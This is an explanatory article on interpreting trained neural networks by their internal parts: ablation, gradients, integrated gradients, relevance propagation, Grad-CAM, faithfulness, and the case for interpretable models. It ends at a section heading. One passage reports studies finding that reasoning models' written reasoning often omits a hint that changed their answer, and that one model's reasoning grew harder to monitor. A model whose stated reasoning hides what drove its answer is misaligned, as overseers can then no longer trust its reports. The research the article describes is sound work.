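# Explaining trained neural networks by their internal parts

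## What does it mean to explain a network by its own parts?

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted, rather than on rules that a person wrote. The developers choose the network's layout and its training examples, but not what the numbers end up computing. Nobody can tell what they compute just by looking at them, since a single prediction can take millions of multiplications. Explaining a network by its own parts means identifying a part of the trained network, such as a neuron or a group of connected units, and stating how it contributes to the output.

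*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, traces the idea of explaining a network by its own parts to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network's units could learn to encode interpretable properties, and to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman tracked a network's internal states as it processed a sentence word by word. Much of the work in the 2010s was on image classifiers, while most current work is on transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

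### Weights, neurons, activations and gradients

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A neuron's output for a given input is its *activation*. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations vary from input to input.

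A network with two neurons is small enough to work by hand:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
y  = 2*h1 - h2
```

Here x1 and x2 are the input variables (pixels, in an image network), h1 and h2 are the neurons, and y is the output. ReLU is a common nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For the input (3, 1), the sum is 4 and the difference is 2, so h1 = 4, h2 = 2 and y = 2*4 - 2 = 6. Running a network from input to output like this is called a *forward pass*.

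One way to find what each neuron contributed to that 6 is to remove a neuron's contribution and run the network again, which researchers call *ablation*. With h1 at zero, y = -2. With h1 restored and h2 at zero, y = 8. So h1 added 8 to the output and h2 subtracted 2. These effects add up to 6 only because y is a weighted sum of h1 and h2; with another nonlinear layer on top, they may not add up to the output. The effects also depend on the input. For (1, 3), the difference is negative, so h2 is already zero and ablating it leaves y at 8. In real networks too, the effect of disturbing a neuron can vary with the context and with which other neurons the experimenter disturbs at the same time, as Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) note in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works.

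A *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes when one number in the network changes very slightly. If x2 rises from 1 to 1.1, h1 becomes 4.1, h2 becomes 1.9 and y becomes 6.3. The output changes three times as much as x2, so the gradient of y with respect to x2 is 3. The gradient with respect to x1 is 1. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all such gradients in one pass from the output back to the input, and it requires the weights and activations. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, while explanations use gradients with respect to input variables or activations.

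### Image networks and transformers

An image network takes a grid of pixels as input. Its convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in the grid, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. All the neurons that share a set of weights form a *channel*. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues (2017) index a neuron by its layer, its two coordinates in the image and its channel; a layer and channel without coordinates refer to the whole channel. The last layer outputs one score for each class, such as "boat". According to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a summary of that article, the layers of the image network GoogLeNet build up from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

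A transformer works on text, cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding. From there on every token position has its own running vector, the *residual stream*, a term from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. If r stands for the residual stream and L for the number of the layer, then

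```
r'(L) = r(L-1) + Attention(r(L-1))
r(L)  = r'(L)  + MLP(r'(L))
```

An attention layer consists of several *attention heads* that work in parallel. For each token, a head compares a query vector with a key vector from every token it has access to, and turns the results into attention weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors, and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe this as moving information from one token's stream to another's. They stress that the attention weights determine only where the information comes from, while a separate part of the head determines what information is moved.

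The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. Like h1 and h2 above, each of its neurons has input weights, a nonlinear function and output weights. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes information between positions, while MLP layers often transform it or retrieve facts. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the final residual stream into *logits*, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the transformer gives it of coming next.

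Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the stream's final value is the original embedding plus everything the heads and MLP layers have written. A logit is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each component. (A *component* is any part of a network that one can name and alter.) This sum ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling step that, for a fixed input, roughly multiplies everything by one number. It also counts only what each component adds directly, not its effect through later layers. Even so, few other architectures can be decomposed this neatly. A transformer with no layers has only the path from embedding to unembedding, and the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues find traces of this path in larger models too, where it seems to help with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama".

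The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A single head often works with 64 or 128 dimensions, and one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, which is some reason to treat the individual neuron as a natural unit. The residual stream has no such function, so rotating its whole vector space and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would leave the model's behavior exactly the same. Because no single coordinate of the stream has special standing, researchers who study it usually look for *directions*, which are vectors in the space of activations that may point along any mixture of its axes. A *feature* is the property of the input that a neuron or direction represents.

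Current models vary the design. Barez and colleagues mention that Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use variants of attention, and that DeepSeek-V3 also uses a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only some of many MLP blocks. The terms "head", "MLP neuron" and "residual stream" still apply.

### Two familiar distinctions

*Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, divides the field into two approaches. *Interpretability by design* restricts training to models that people can read, such as a linear regression or a short decision tree. *Post-hoc* interpretability applies a method after the model is trained. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Interpretable machine learning* and add that restricting the type of model can lower predictive accuracy. A post-hoc method leaves the predictions unchanged,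 but it may describe a complicated model badly.

Post-hoc methods divide further by whether they need access to the model's internals. A *model-agnostic* method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, measuring how the output changes when the input is altered. LIME, for example, perturbs one input many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. A *model-specific* method analyses parts of the model. Molnar's example is finding the images to which a neuron responds most. Explanations by neurons, directions or circuits are post hoc and model-specific.

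A variant of the toy network shows how much the second distinction matters. The variant replaces h1 with two identical neurons, each computing ReLU(x1 + x2), and its output y is their sum minus h2. It gives the same output as the original for every input, so a model-agnostic method cannot tell the two networks apart, but ablation can. For the input (3, 1), removing one of the twin neurons leaves y at 2, whereas removing h1 from the original left it at -2. An engineer who wants to edit the network needs this information, but an applicant who has been refused credit by a bank's model does not need it to learn what to change in the next application.

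Molnar warns that "the lines are blurred" and gives several examples. Logistic regression counts as interpretable by design, but its coefficients have to be processed after training before they can be read as odds ratios. Boosted tree ensembles count as opaque, but they resemble a readable additive model if each tree is limited to a single split. In a linear regression, multiplying each input value by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, so a standard model-agnostic explanation can be computed from the model's own parts. Räuker and colleagues describe a similar overlap in neural networks, where some work trains networks with few non-zero weights to make the connections easier to follow, and then applies post-hoc methods to the neurons.

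The claim that a model is "interpretable by design" needs verifying like any other, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They cite attention as an example. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on whether the weights reflect how the model reaches its output.

### Internals as a means and internals as the answer

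The term "model-specific" covers both explanations that use a network's internal parts only in the calculation and explanations that present those parts as the answer. A gradient map, which marks the pixels to which an image classifier's output is most sensitive, is of the first kind. It is model-specific because nobody can compute it efficiently without the weights and activations, but the person who receives it learns about pixels rather than neurons. An explanation of the second kind presents an internal part such as a neuron, a direction or a circuit.

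In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) sought a "functional understanding" of the network rather than a mechanistic or algorithmic one. They wanted to characterise black-box behaviour "without however trying to elucidate its inner workings". They define an explanation as the collection of input variables, in a domain that people can interpret, that contributed to a decision on a given example. Their methods nonetheless use the network's inner layers. Relevance propagation, one of the techniques they describe, starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons. Every neuron along the way receives a score, but the final heatmap shows only the pixels' scores.

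Five years later Räuker and colleagues chose the opposite scope, "inner" interpretability. They sort methods by the part of the network that each helps to explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations. An *attribution* is a score for how much something contributed to an output. They leave attribution to inputs out of the survey, though they grant that it is valuable. Their chapter on neurons still includes gradient-based attribution, because the same calculation can score a neuron instead of a pixel. In the toy network, one backward sweep gives a gradient of 3 for x2 and 2 for h1. The two kinds of explanation therefore differ in what receives the score, and a small change can turn a method of one kind into the other. Montavon and colleagues point out that one can filter relevance propagation to keep only what flows through a chosen neuron.

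Explaining a network by its internal parts requires claims about what is inside it, which a heatmap does not. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists several conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation, one of which is that it be "ontic", meaning that it refers to real entities within the model. For example, if someone claims that a certain neuron carries the information "dog", others can find that neuron and remove or alter it.

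The word "mechanistic" does not mark this boundary reliably. Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) distinguishes four uses. The narrow technical sense requires a causal claim, the broad one covers any study of a model's internals, and the other two refer to research communities. Barez and colleagues use a narrow sense, in which an analysis must both examine the internals and intervene on them to establish cause and effect. By that definition a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations, is not mechanistic until someone uses the direction it learned to change the model's behaviour. Others count probes as mechanistic, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) observes, although probing long predates the term's popularity.

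### One output, or what the model has learned

A person can ask why the network called this picture a boat, or what the network has learned about boats. Mitros and Mac Namee (2018) make the difference between these questions the main division among post-hoc methods in *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, and place model-agnostic and model-specific techniques on both sides. Montavon and colleagues use "explanation" only for single decisions, and "interpretation" for translating a learned concept, such as a class, into something people can look at, for instance an image constructed to make the class score as high as possible.

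For the toy network, "h1 added 8 and h2 took off 2" explains only the output for (3, 1). "h2 is active only when x1 exceeds x2, and lowers the output by the excess" describes what the network computes for any input. In a network this small, the general description is also enough to work out each individual output. In a network with millions of neurons it no longer is, and knowing what a neuron usually responds to doesn't show how much it affected a particular output.

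Research on *circuits*, which are sets of connected components said to carry out one task, is split in the same way. Some researchers collect many inputs that require one ability, such as comparing two numbers, and look for a small set of components that reproduces the model's performance on all of them. Others trace how features inside the model combine to produce the output for one prompt.

| Method | Uses the inside of the model? | The answer is in terms of | What it explains |
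|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | No | Input variables | One output |
| Gradient map | Yes | Input variables | One output |
| Constructed image for a class | Yes | Input variables | What the model has learned |
| Images that most excite a neuron | Yes | A neuron | What the model has learned |
| Probe | Yes | A direction | What the model has learned |
| Circuit for an ability | Yes | Connected components | What the model has learned |
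| Circuit for one prompt | Yes | Connected features | One output |

*Explaining Explanations* (2018) sorted the literature into methods that explain how a network processes data and methods that explain how it represents data internally. It found far fewer methods for explaining representation, and attributes this to the difficulty of evaluating them.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that plausibility does not depend on whether the explanation is faithful, or even on whether the model was right. Murdoch and colleagues use a similar concept to faithfulness, *descriptive accuracy*, which is the degree to which a method objectively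 captures the relationships a model has learned.

An explanation can be convincing without matching the model's reasoning, and vice versa. For Jacovi and Goldberg, a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg also construct a case to show that usefulness is not evidence of faithfulness. A system explains a model's outputs by highlighting parts of the text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon do better with the system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct outputs. But the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached those outputs. They conclude that human judgement should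 play no part in measuring faithfulness, because if people already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation.

The same confusion can arise with internal parts. Suppose the ten images that most strongly activate a neuron all show dogs. The label "dog neuron" is then highly plausible. Räuker and colleagues reason that if the label is right in the strong sense that only this neuron detects dogs, ablating it should make the network worse at classifying dogs. If ablation has no effect, the label describes the ten images but doesn't explain how the network classifies. Even this test needs care, because in the variant of the toy network with twin neurons, removing one twin does only half the damage.

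The definition is hard to apply because nobody has independent access to a model's "true reasoning process". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that the results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many such measurements assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is doubtful for explanations by internal parts. The twin-neuron network is a mild counterexample, since one could say that it does the same reasoning in two halves. Barez and colleagues point to a more serious kind, in which two models behave identically but one relies on properties that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts.

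Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic who looks for an input on which it departs from the model will always find one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view.

An explanation of a network can be partly right. Suppose someone explains the toy network with the formula y = x1 + 3*x2. The formula matches the network's output exactly when x1 is at least as large as x2 and their sum is not negative. For (3, 1), both give 6. For (1, 3), which is outside that region, the formula gives 10 and the network gives 8. Even within the region, the formula describes only how the output depends on the input. It fits the twin-neuron network equally well there, so an engineer cannot use it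 to work out which neurons either network contains.

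## Why do explanations of deep networks look inside the model?

Most published explanations of deep networks are post hoc, at least in medicine, where reviewers have counted them. It is less clear how many depend on the model's internal parts, and the counts give almost no information about explanations that identify a neuron or a circuit.

### How common the approach is

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in radiology and nuclear medicine* reviews 75 studies that applied deep learning to medical images. Of these, 54 explained a model after training (post-hoc), 17 used a model with a built-in explanation, and four did both. The COVID-19 detection studies reviewed in *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (2020) used only post-hoc methods.

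A post-hoc method does not have to use the model's internals, however. *COVID-19 Detection on Chest X-ray and CT Scan* reviewed the 100 most cited papers on that subject and found that only 25 explained their model. These mostly used class activation mapping, which is model-specific because it makes a heatmap from the activations of a convolutional layer. LIME appeared less often.

Outside imaging, post-hoc methods also lead, with 51 papers in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), but the most common single method is SHAP, with 17 papers. SHAP estimates how much each input variable contributes to an output by considering many combinations of the other variables. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based variant of class activation mapping, is second, with seven.

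Banks and insurers also favour scores for input variables. In the Bank of England's survey of 118 firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 81% of those using AI used some explainability method. The most popular were general rankings of input variables (72%) and SHAP (64%). But the firms were mostly not explaining deep networks. Gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees and is standard for tables of customer data, made up 32% of their use cases, and transformers 10%. The 64% also does not measure the use of model-agnostic methods, because SHAP includes both KernelSHAP, which needs only inputs and outputs, and TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of the trees.

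The claim that model-specific methods dominate holds up fairly well for research on medical images but poorly for tabular data. Even in imaging, the leading methods produce heatmaps, so their popularity isn't evidence that explanations by neurons or circuits are common.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) attribute the turn towards internals to a change in the questions researchers asked. Much early work used models that were small enough to read. As networks grew, researchers asked why a model had made a particular decision, and developed attribution methods such as heatmaps, LIME and SHAP. Once models could generalise more widely, some researchers began to ask how a model solves a whole class of problems, and looked for the answer in its components.

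### What the inside of a network offers

A score for an input variable can only point to something in the input. A heatmap that highlights a dog's ear doesn't show whether the network used the ear's shape, its fur or the edge between ear and background. *Methods Overview* gives two reasons for having special methods for neural networks. The networks learn features and concepts in their hidden layers, and gradients make the methods efficient to compute.

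Sharkey and colleagues add that those features may not be the ones a person would use, so researchers cannot simply guess them. They cite image models that recognise elephants by their hide rather than their shape, and others that identify a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it. But researchers made both findings without looking inside an ordinary trained network. They demonstrated the preference for texture by showing networks altered pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and recording the answers. They found the reliance on fingers using a network designed to add up evidence from small patches of the image, which makes each patch's contribution easy to read.

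Their example of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, is more persuasive. A small transformer learned to do it by representing numbers as waves and combining them with trigonometric identities. Researchers understood this method only afterwards, by analysing the network itself. Attribution to inputs would have shown that both numbers affect the sum, which is true of any correct method of addition.

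Networks are also unusually easy to experiment on. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have a level of access and control that is not possible with biological brains. They can record every activation exactly, change one, and run the same input again with everything else held fixed. This lets them test causal claims about a component, as in the ablations of the toy network, but they still have to decide which components to study. Early work examined neurons one at a time, and many turned out to respond to several unrelated things. Experimenters can also set an activation to a value it never takes in normal use, and the result may then reveal little about how the network usually works.

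### What the calculation costs

Using gradients saves a lot of computation. When a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, the backward pass multiplies by the transpose of that matrix to get the gradients with respect to the layer's inputs. Training needs another multiplication of the same size to get the gradients with respect to the weights. A full backward pass therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes, and one that skips the weight gradients, which a heatmap doesn't need, takes about as much as one. Including the initial forward pass, computing the gradients for all the input variables at once takes as much computation as two or three forward passes.

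By default, LIME's software runs the model on 1,000 altered copies of an image, or 5,000 of a text or table row. KernelSHAP's default is to test 2,048 combinations of input variables plus two more for each variable, or 2,248 for 100 variables. For each combination, it fills in the variables left out with values from a set of background examples, running the model once per example.

| Method | Cost in forward passes | Time at 10 milliseconds per pass |
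|---|---|---|
| One gradient for all input variables | 2 to 3 | 0.02 to 0.03 seconds |
| LIME, image | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| LIME, text or table | 5,000 | 50 seconds |
| KernelSHAP, 100 variables, 1 background example | 2,248 | 22 seconds |
| KernelSHAP, 100 variables, 100 background examples | 224,800 | 37 minutes |

Processing many copies in parallel shortens the wait but leaves the amount of arithmetic unchanged.

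The comparison somewhat understates the compute that gradient-based explanations need. The *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* warns that these explanations are noisy for large networks, and a common remedy is to combine the gradients from many altered inputs. If each gradient takes as much compute as three forward passes, 300 altered inputs take the equivalent of 900 passes, nearly as many as LIME's default for an image. Studying internal parts can also take a lot of compute, since ablating a thousand neurons one by one requires a thousand forward passes for a single input.

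### The case for interpretable models instead

Post-hoc methods are practical because they work on models people already use. *Explainable AI*, an overview for radiologists, points out that a hospital can apply them to a network already running in the clinic. This is a reason to explain a network after training, though it doesn't settle whether the hospital should have bought that network. This advantage also doesn't justify looking inside the network, because post-hoc methods are often model-agnostic, as the same overview observes.

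Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks that people often should not rely on explanations of black box models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argues that an explanation completely faithful to the model would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, Rudin argues, people cannot trust it, and so they cannot trust the model it explains.

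An explanation may also be correct but leave out too much. A heatmap shows which parts of an image the network used but not how it used them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks much like the one for "transverse flute".

Rudin argues that black boxes are not generally more accurate than simple models, the usual reason given for using them, especially on tabular data whose variables are already meaningful. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences is about as accurate as COMPAS. She also argues more generally that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. A readable model also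 makes mistakes in the data easier to spot, so the next version may be more accurate.

Rudin's argument about faithfulness is strongest against methods that fit a second model to the first. *Methods Overview* cites her when it cautions against using LIME and SHAP to justify high-stakes decisions, because they are themselves a kind of model on top of the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) similarly describes a post-hoc explanation as an output of the explanation method, not of the model. An ablation, by contrast, measures the network itself, as when removing h1 lowers the toy network's output from 6 to -2. But if a researcher then calls a neuron a "dog detector", Rudin's objection applies again, because the label is a simplified description that can be wrong for some inputs.

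The way people use post-hoc methods also supports her view. *What's meant by explainable model* (2023) looked at papers that applied AI to some problem, added a post-hoc method and called the result explainable. Of these, 81% did not evaluate the explanation method at all. Researchers who invent methods evaluate them more often, but not always. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) examined 312 papers from major conferences between 2014 and 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked right, while 58% included a quantitative test.

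Some of the papers without a quantitative test justified leaving it out on the ground that their model was interpretable by design, but Jacovi and Goldberg do not accept this as an exemption. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* also reports Zachary Lipton's objection that even a transparent model stops being interpretable once it is too large for a person to take in. Molnar would call only the simplest models, such as a very short tree, "entirely interpretable". He also sees a problem in the abundance of good models that Rudin relies on. If several readable models perform equally well but explain the data differently, it is unclear which to interpret.

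The most serious limit on Rudin's case is that it depends on the kind of data. Three rules can match COMPAS because someone has already turned a person's history into an age and a number of offences. Nobody has done the equivalent for raw pixels or text in general, and no short list of rules can translate a document. A replacement model also cannot help Sharkey and colleagues, who want to learn from networks that outperform the tools people have designed, for instance in predicting protein structure. If such a network has learned something that scientists don't know, they have to study that network to find it.

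Anyone who prefers a black box for decisions about bail or credit should therefore have to justify that choice by comparing it with an interpretable model, as Rudin rightly asks. This comparison usually can't be made for a language model, because there is no interpretable alternative.

### Networks designed to be readable

For images, Rudin favours networks with readable steps built in, and two designs are prominent. A *prototype network* compares the input with examples from its training data and classifies it by a weighted sum of the similarities. A recent version, ProtoViT (2024), does this with a vision transformer. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a set of concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour, and uses only those predictions to choose the class. A user who sees a wrong concept can correct it and see how the answer changes. However, someone usually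 has to supply the concept labels for training, and the concept scores can carry information beyond the named concepts.

*Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) charts a rise in papers on such networks from 2018 to 2025, about half of them medical. These networks can lose little or no accuracy, at least on modest tasks. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, added prototype and memory layers to existing designs and claims to have maintained or improved their performance. The image tests used CIFAR10 and similar datasets of very small images, so they are weak evidence about larger systems.

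La Rosa kept most of the original black-box network, which helped preserve its performance but left much of the computation as hard to interpret as before. A prototype network can show which training image it matched, but ordinary deep layers determine what counts as similar. Someone who wants to know why two images matched has to look inside those layers or settle for a post-hoc heatmap.

Interpretable design is less common in language models. Sharkey and colleagues list Backpack models, which build each prediction from separate vectors for the senses of words, and OpenAI has trained small transformers in which nearly all weights are zero. The most capable assistants in 2026 use neither design. Interpretable design is a realistic option for a hospital commissioning an image classifier, but not yet for a company that wants a general-purpose assistant.

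### Closed models and written reasoning

Many organisations that depend on a network have no access to its weights, activations or gradients. A company that rents a model over the internet normally just sends text and gets text back. It can still use model-agnostic methods, but it has to pay for every altered copy of the input it sends. Research on internal parts is therefore done mostly at the companies that own the models, or on models whose weights are public.

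The problem is growing in British finance. In 2024, 46% of firms that used or planned to use AI told the Bank of England that they only partly understood their AI technologies, largely because other companies had made the models. Third parties supplied a third of use cases that year. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), they now supply 39% of systems, and 53% of those that firms rate as most consequential. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and questions changed between the surveys, so the trend is approximate.

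Some firms have concluded that they should rely less on understanding the model. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants described the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings as untenable or not fully effective for complex AI. Several wanted more testing and monitoring of what whole systems do. By "inner workings" they meant how inputs map to outputs, which is less than research on neurons and circuits tries to find out.

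Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides another source of explanation that needs no access to the weights. The text is easy to obtain and in plain language, and on a problem with many steps the model may need the written steps to reach the answer. But the text is itself an output of the model, and it can omit what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and selected cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

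## What do gradients and attention weights say about one prediction?

Anyone with access to a network's weights can score how much each input variable contributes to a prediction, without relying on what the model writes about its own reasoning. The set of scores is called an attribution map, or a *saliency map* when it is an image. There are several ways to calculate the scores, and they can give different results for the same variable and prediction.

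### From the gradient to integrated gradients

Let f be the output to explain, such as an image network's score for "boat", and let x_i be one input variable. The two simplest attributions are

```
Gradient:           a_i = df/dx_i
Gradient * input:   a_i = x_i * df/dx_i
```

The toy network with two neurons outputs 6 for the input (3, 1), and its gradient there is (1, 3). Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching input value gives (3, 3), and these two values add up to the output.

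Both methods can miss a variable that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of f(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x fell to 0. In deep networks the gradient is also noisy. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) reports that when the image network VGG-16 was run on consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. *SmoothGrad* reduces this noise by averaging the gradients from many slightly altered copies of the input.

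*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, starts from a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline b to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

```
IG_i = (x_i - b_i) * average of df/dx_i at b + t*(x - b), for t from 0 to 1
```

In practice this takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to f(x) - f(b), a property called *completeness*.

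In the toy network, both neurons are active all the way from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the gradient is constant and the scores are again (3, 3). With (1, 3) as the baseline, where the output is 8, the scores are (3, -5). The score for x2 is now negative because x2 is lower in the input than in the baseline. The gradient with respect to x2 is positive everywhere on the line, so raising x2 would still raise the output.

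Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method with axioms because they found every experimental test ambiguous. If altering the highest-scoring pixels lowers the output, the scores may be right, or the network may be reacting to an unnatural image. One axiom, *implementation invariance*, requires identical scores for any two networks that compute the same function. They also argue that only the straight path from baseline to input always treats interchangeable variables equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four new results, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a certain class of methods. These proofs don't settle whether someone who wants to understand a prediction should accept the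 axioms.

### Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the layers. Under its basic rule, each neuron's share, called its relevance, is split among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

```
R_i = sum over j of  R_j * (x_i * w_ij) / (sum over k of x_k * w_kj)
```

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, x_i is the value that unit i in the layer below sends to it, and w_ij is the weight between them. A common version, ε-LRP, adds a small number to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

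The toy network's output is 2*4 - 2, so h1 receives 8 and h2 receives -2. The sum inside h1 is 3 + 1, so x1 gets three quarters of the 8, or 6, and x2 gets one quarter, or 2. The sum inside h2 is 3 - 1, which splits the -2 into -3 for x1 and +1 for x2. The totals are (3, 3), the same as for gradient times input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that the two methods always agree in ReLU networks without *biases*, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums.

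With biases, LRP scores can depend on how someone has built the network. These two formulas give the same output for every input:

```
ReLU( ReLU(x1) - 1 - ReLU(x2) )
ReLU( ReLU(x1 - 1) - ReLU(x2) )
```

For the input (3, 1), both networks output 1. If biases receive no relevance, LRP gives scores of (1.5, -0.5) for the first formula and (2, -1) for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this kind of dependence on the formula a fundamental weakness. It is a weakness if the scores are supposed to describe the function, but less of one if they are supposed to describe how the network computes it, because the two networks subtract the 1 at different points.

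Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional networks that stops before it reaches the pixels. It starts from the last convolutional layer, where each channel holds a coarse grid of activations, and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to all of them. The average gradient over a channel's grid becomes that channel's weight, and the heatmap is

```
map(position) = ReLU( sum over channels k of  weight_k * activation_k(position) )
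```

If two channels have weights of 2 and -1, and their activations at some position are 3 and 1, the map's value there is 5. The ReLU removes negative totals, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the class. In VGG-16 the map is a 14 by 14 grid stretched over a 224 by 224 pixel image, so Grad-CAM cannot show fine detail. *Guided Grad-CAM* adds detail by multiplying the map by the result of *guided backpropagation*, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass.

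### Why the scores disagree

The most direct method is to remove a variable and run the network again. In the toy network, setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 4, from 6 to 2, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 3, from 6 to 3. These changes add up to 7, more than the original output of 6.

The extra 1 comes from a bend in the function. As x1 falls from 3 to 1, the output falls by the same amount. When x1 drops below x2, h2 switches off and the output falls twice as fast. The gradient at (3, 1) doesn't reflect this faster fall, and the straight line from (0, 0) never passes through the region where it happens. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, average each variable's contribution over all the orders in which the variables can be added. With zeros for the missing variables, x1 adds 3 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its score is 3.5.

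| Method | x1 | x2 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | How fast does the output change when this variable changes slightly? |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 3 | How far would the output fall if this variable went to zero and the gradient stayed the same? |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | How much of the change from the output at (0, 0) comes from this variable, if both move together in a straight line? |
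| Integrated gradients from (1, 3) | 3 | -5 | The same, starting from (1, 3) |
| LRP, basic rule | 3 | 3 | What is this variable's share, if each neuron divides its relevance in proportion to its inputs' contributions? |
| Setting one variable to zero | 4 | 3 | How far does the output fall if only this variable goes to zero? |
| Shapley values with zeros | 3.5 | 2.5 | How much does adding this variable change the output, averaged over both orders? |

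Each of these scores correctly measures a different quantity, and there is not always a reason to prefer one. For the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), integrated gradients from zero give all the credit to x1, while Shapley values give each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

Removing a variable also means choosing what to put in its place. A grey patch over part of a photograph can itself affect the output, so some researchers fill the gap with generated image content, as Samek and colleagues describe.

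### Relevance propagation in transformers

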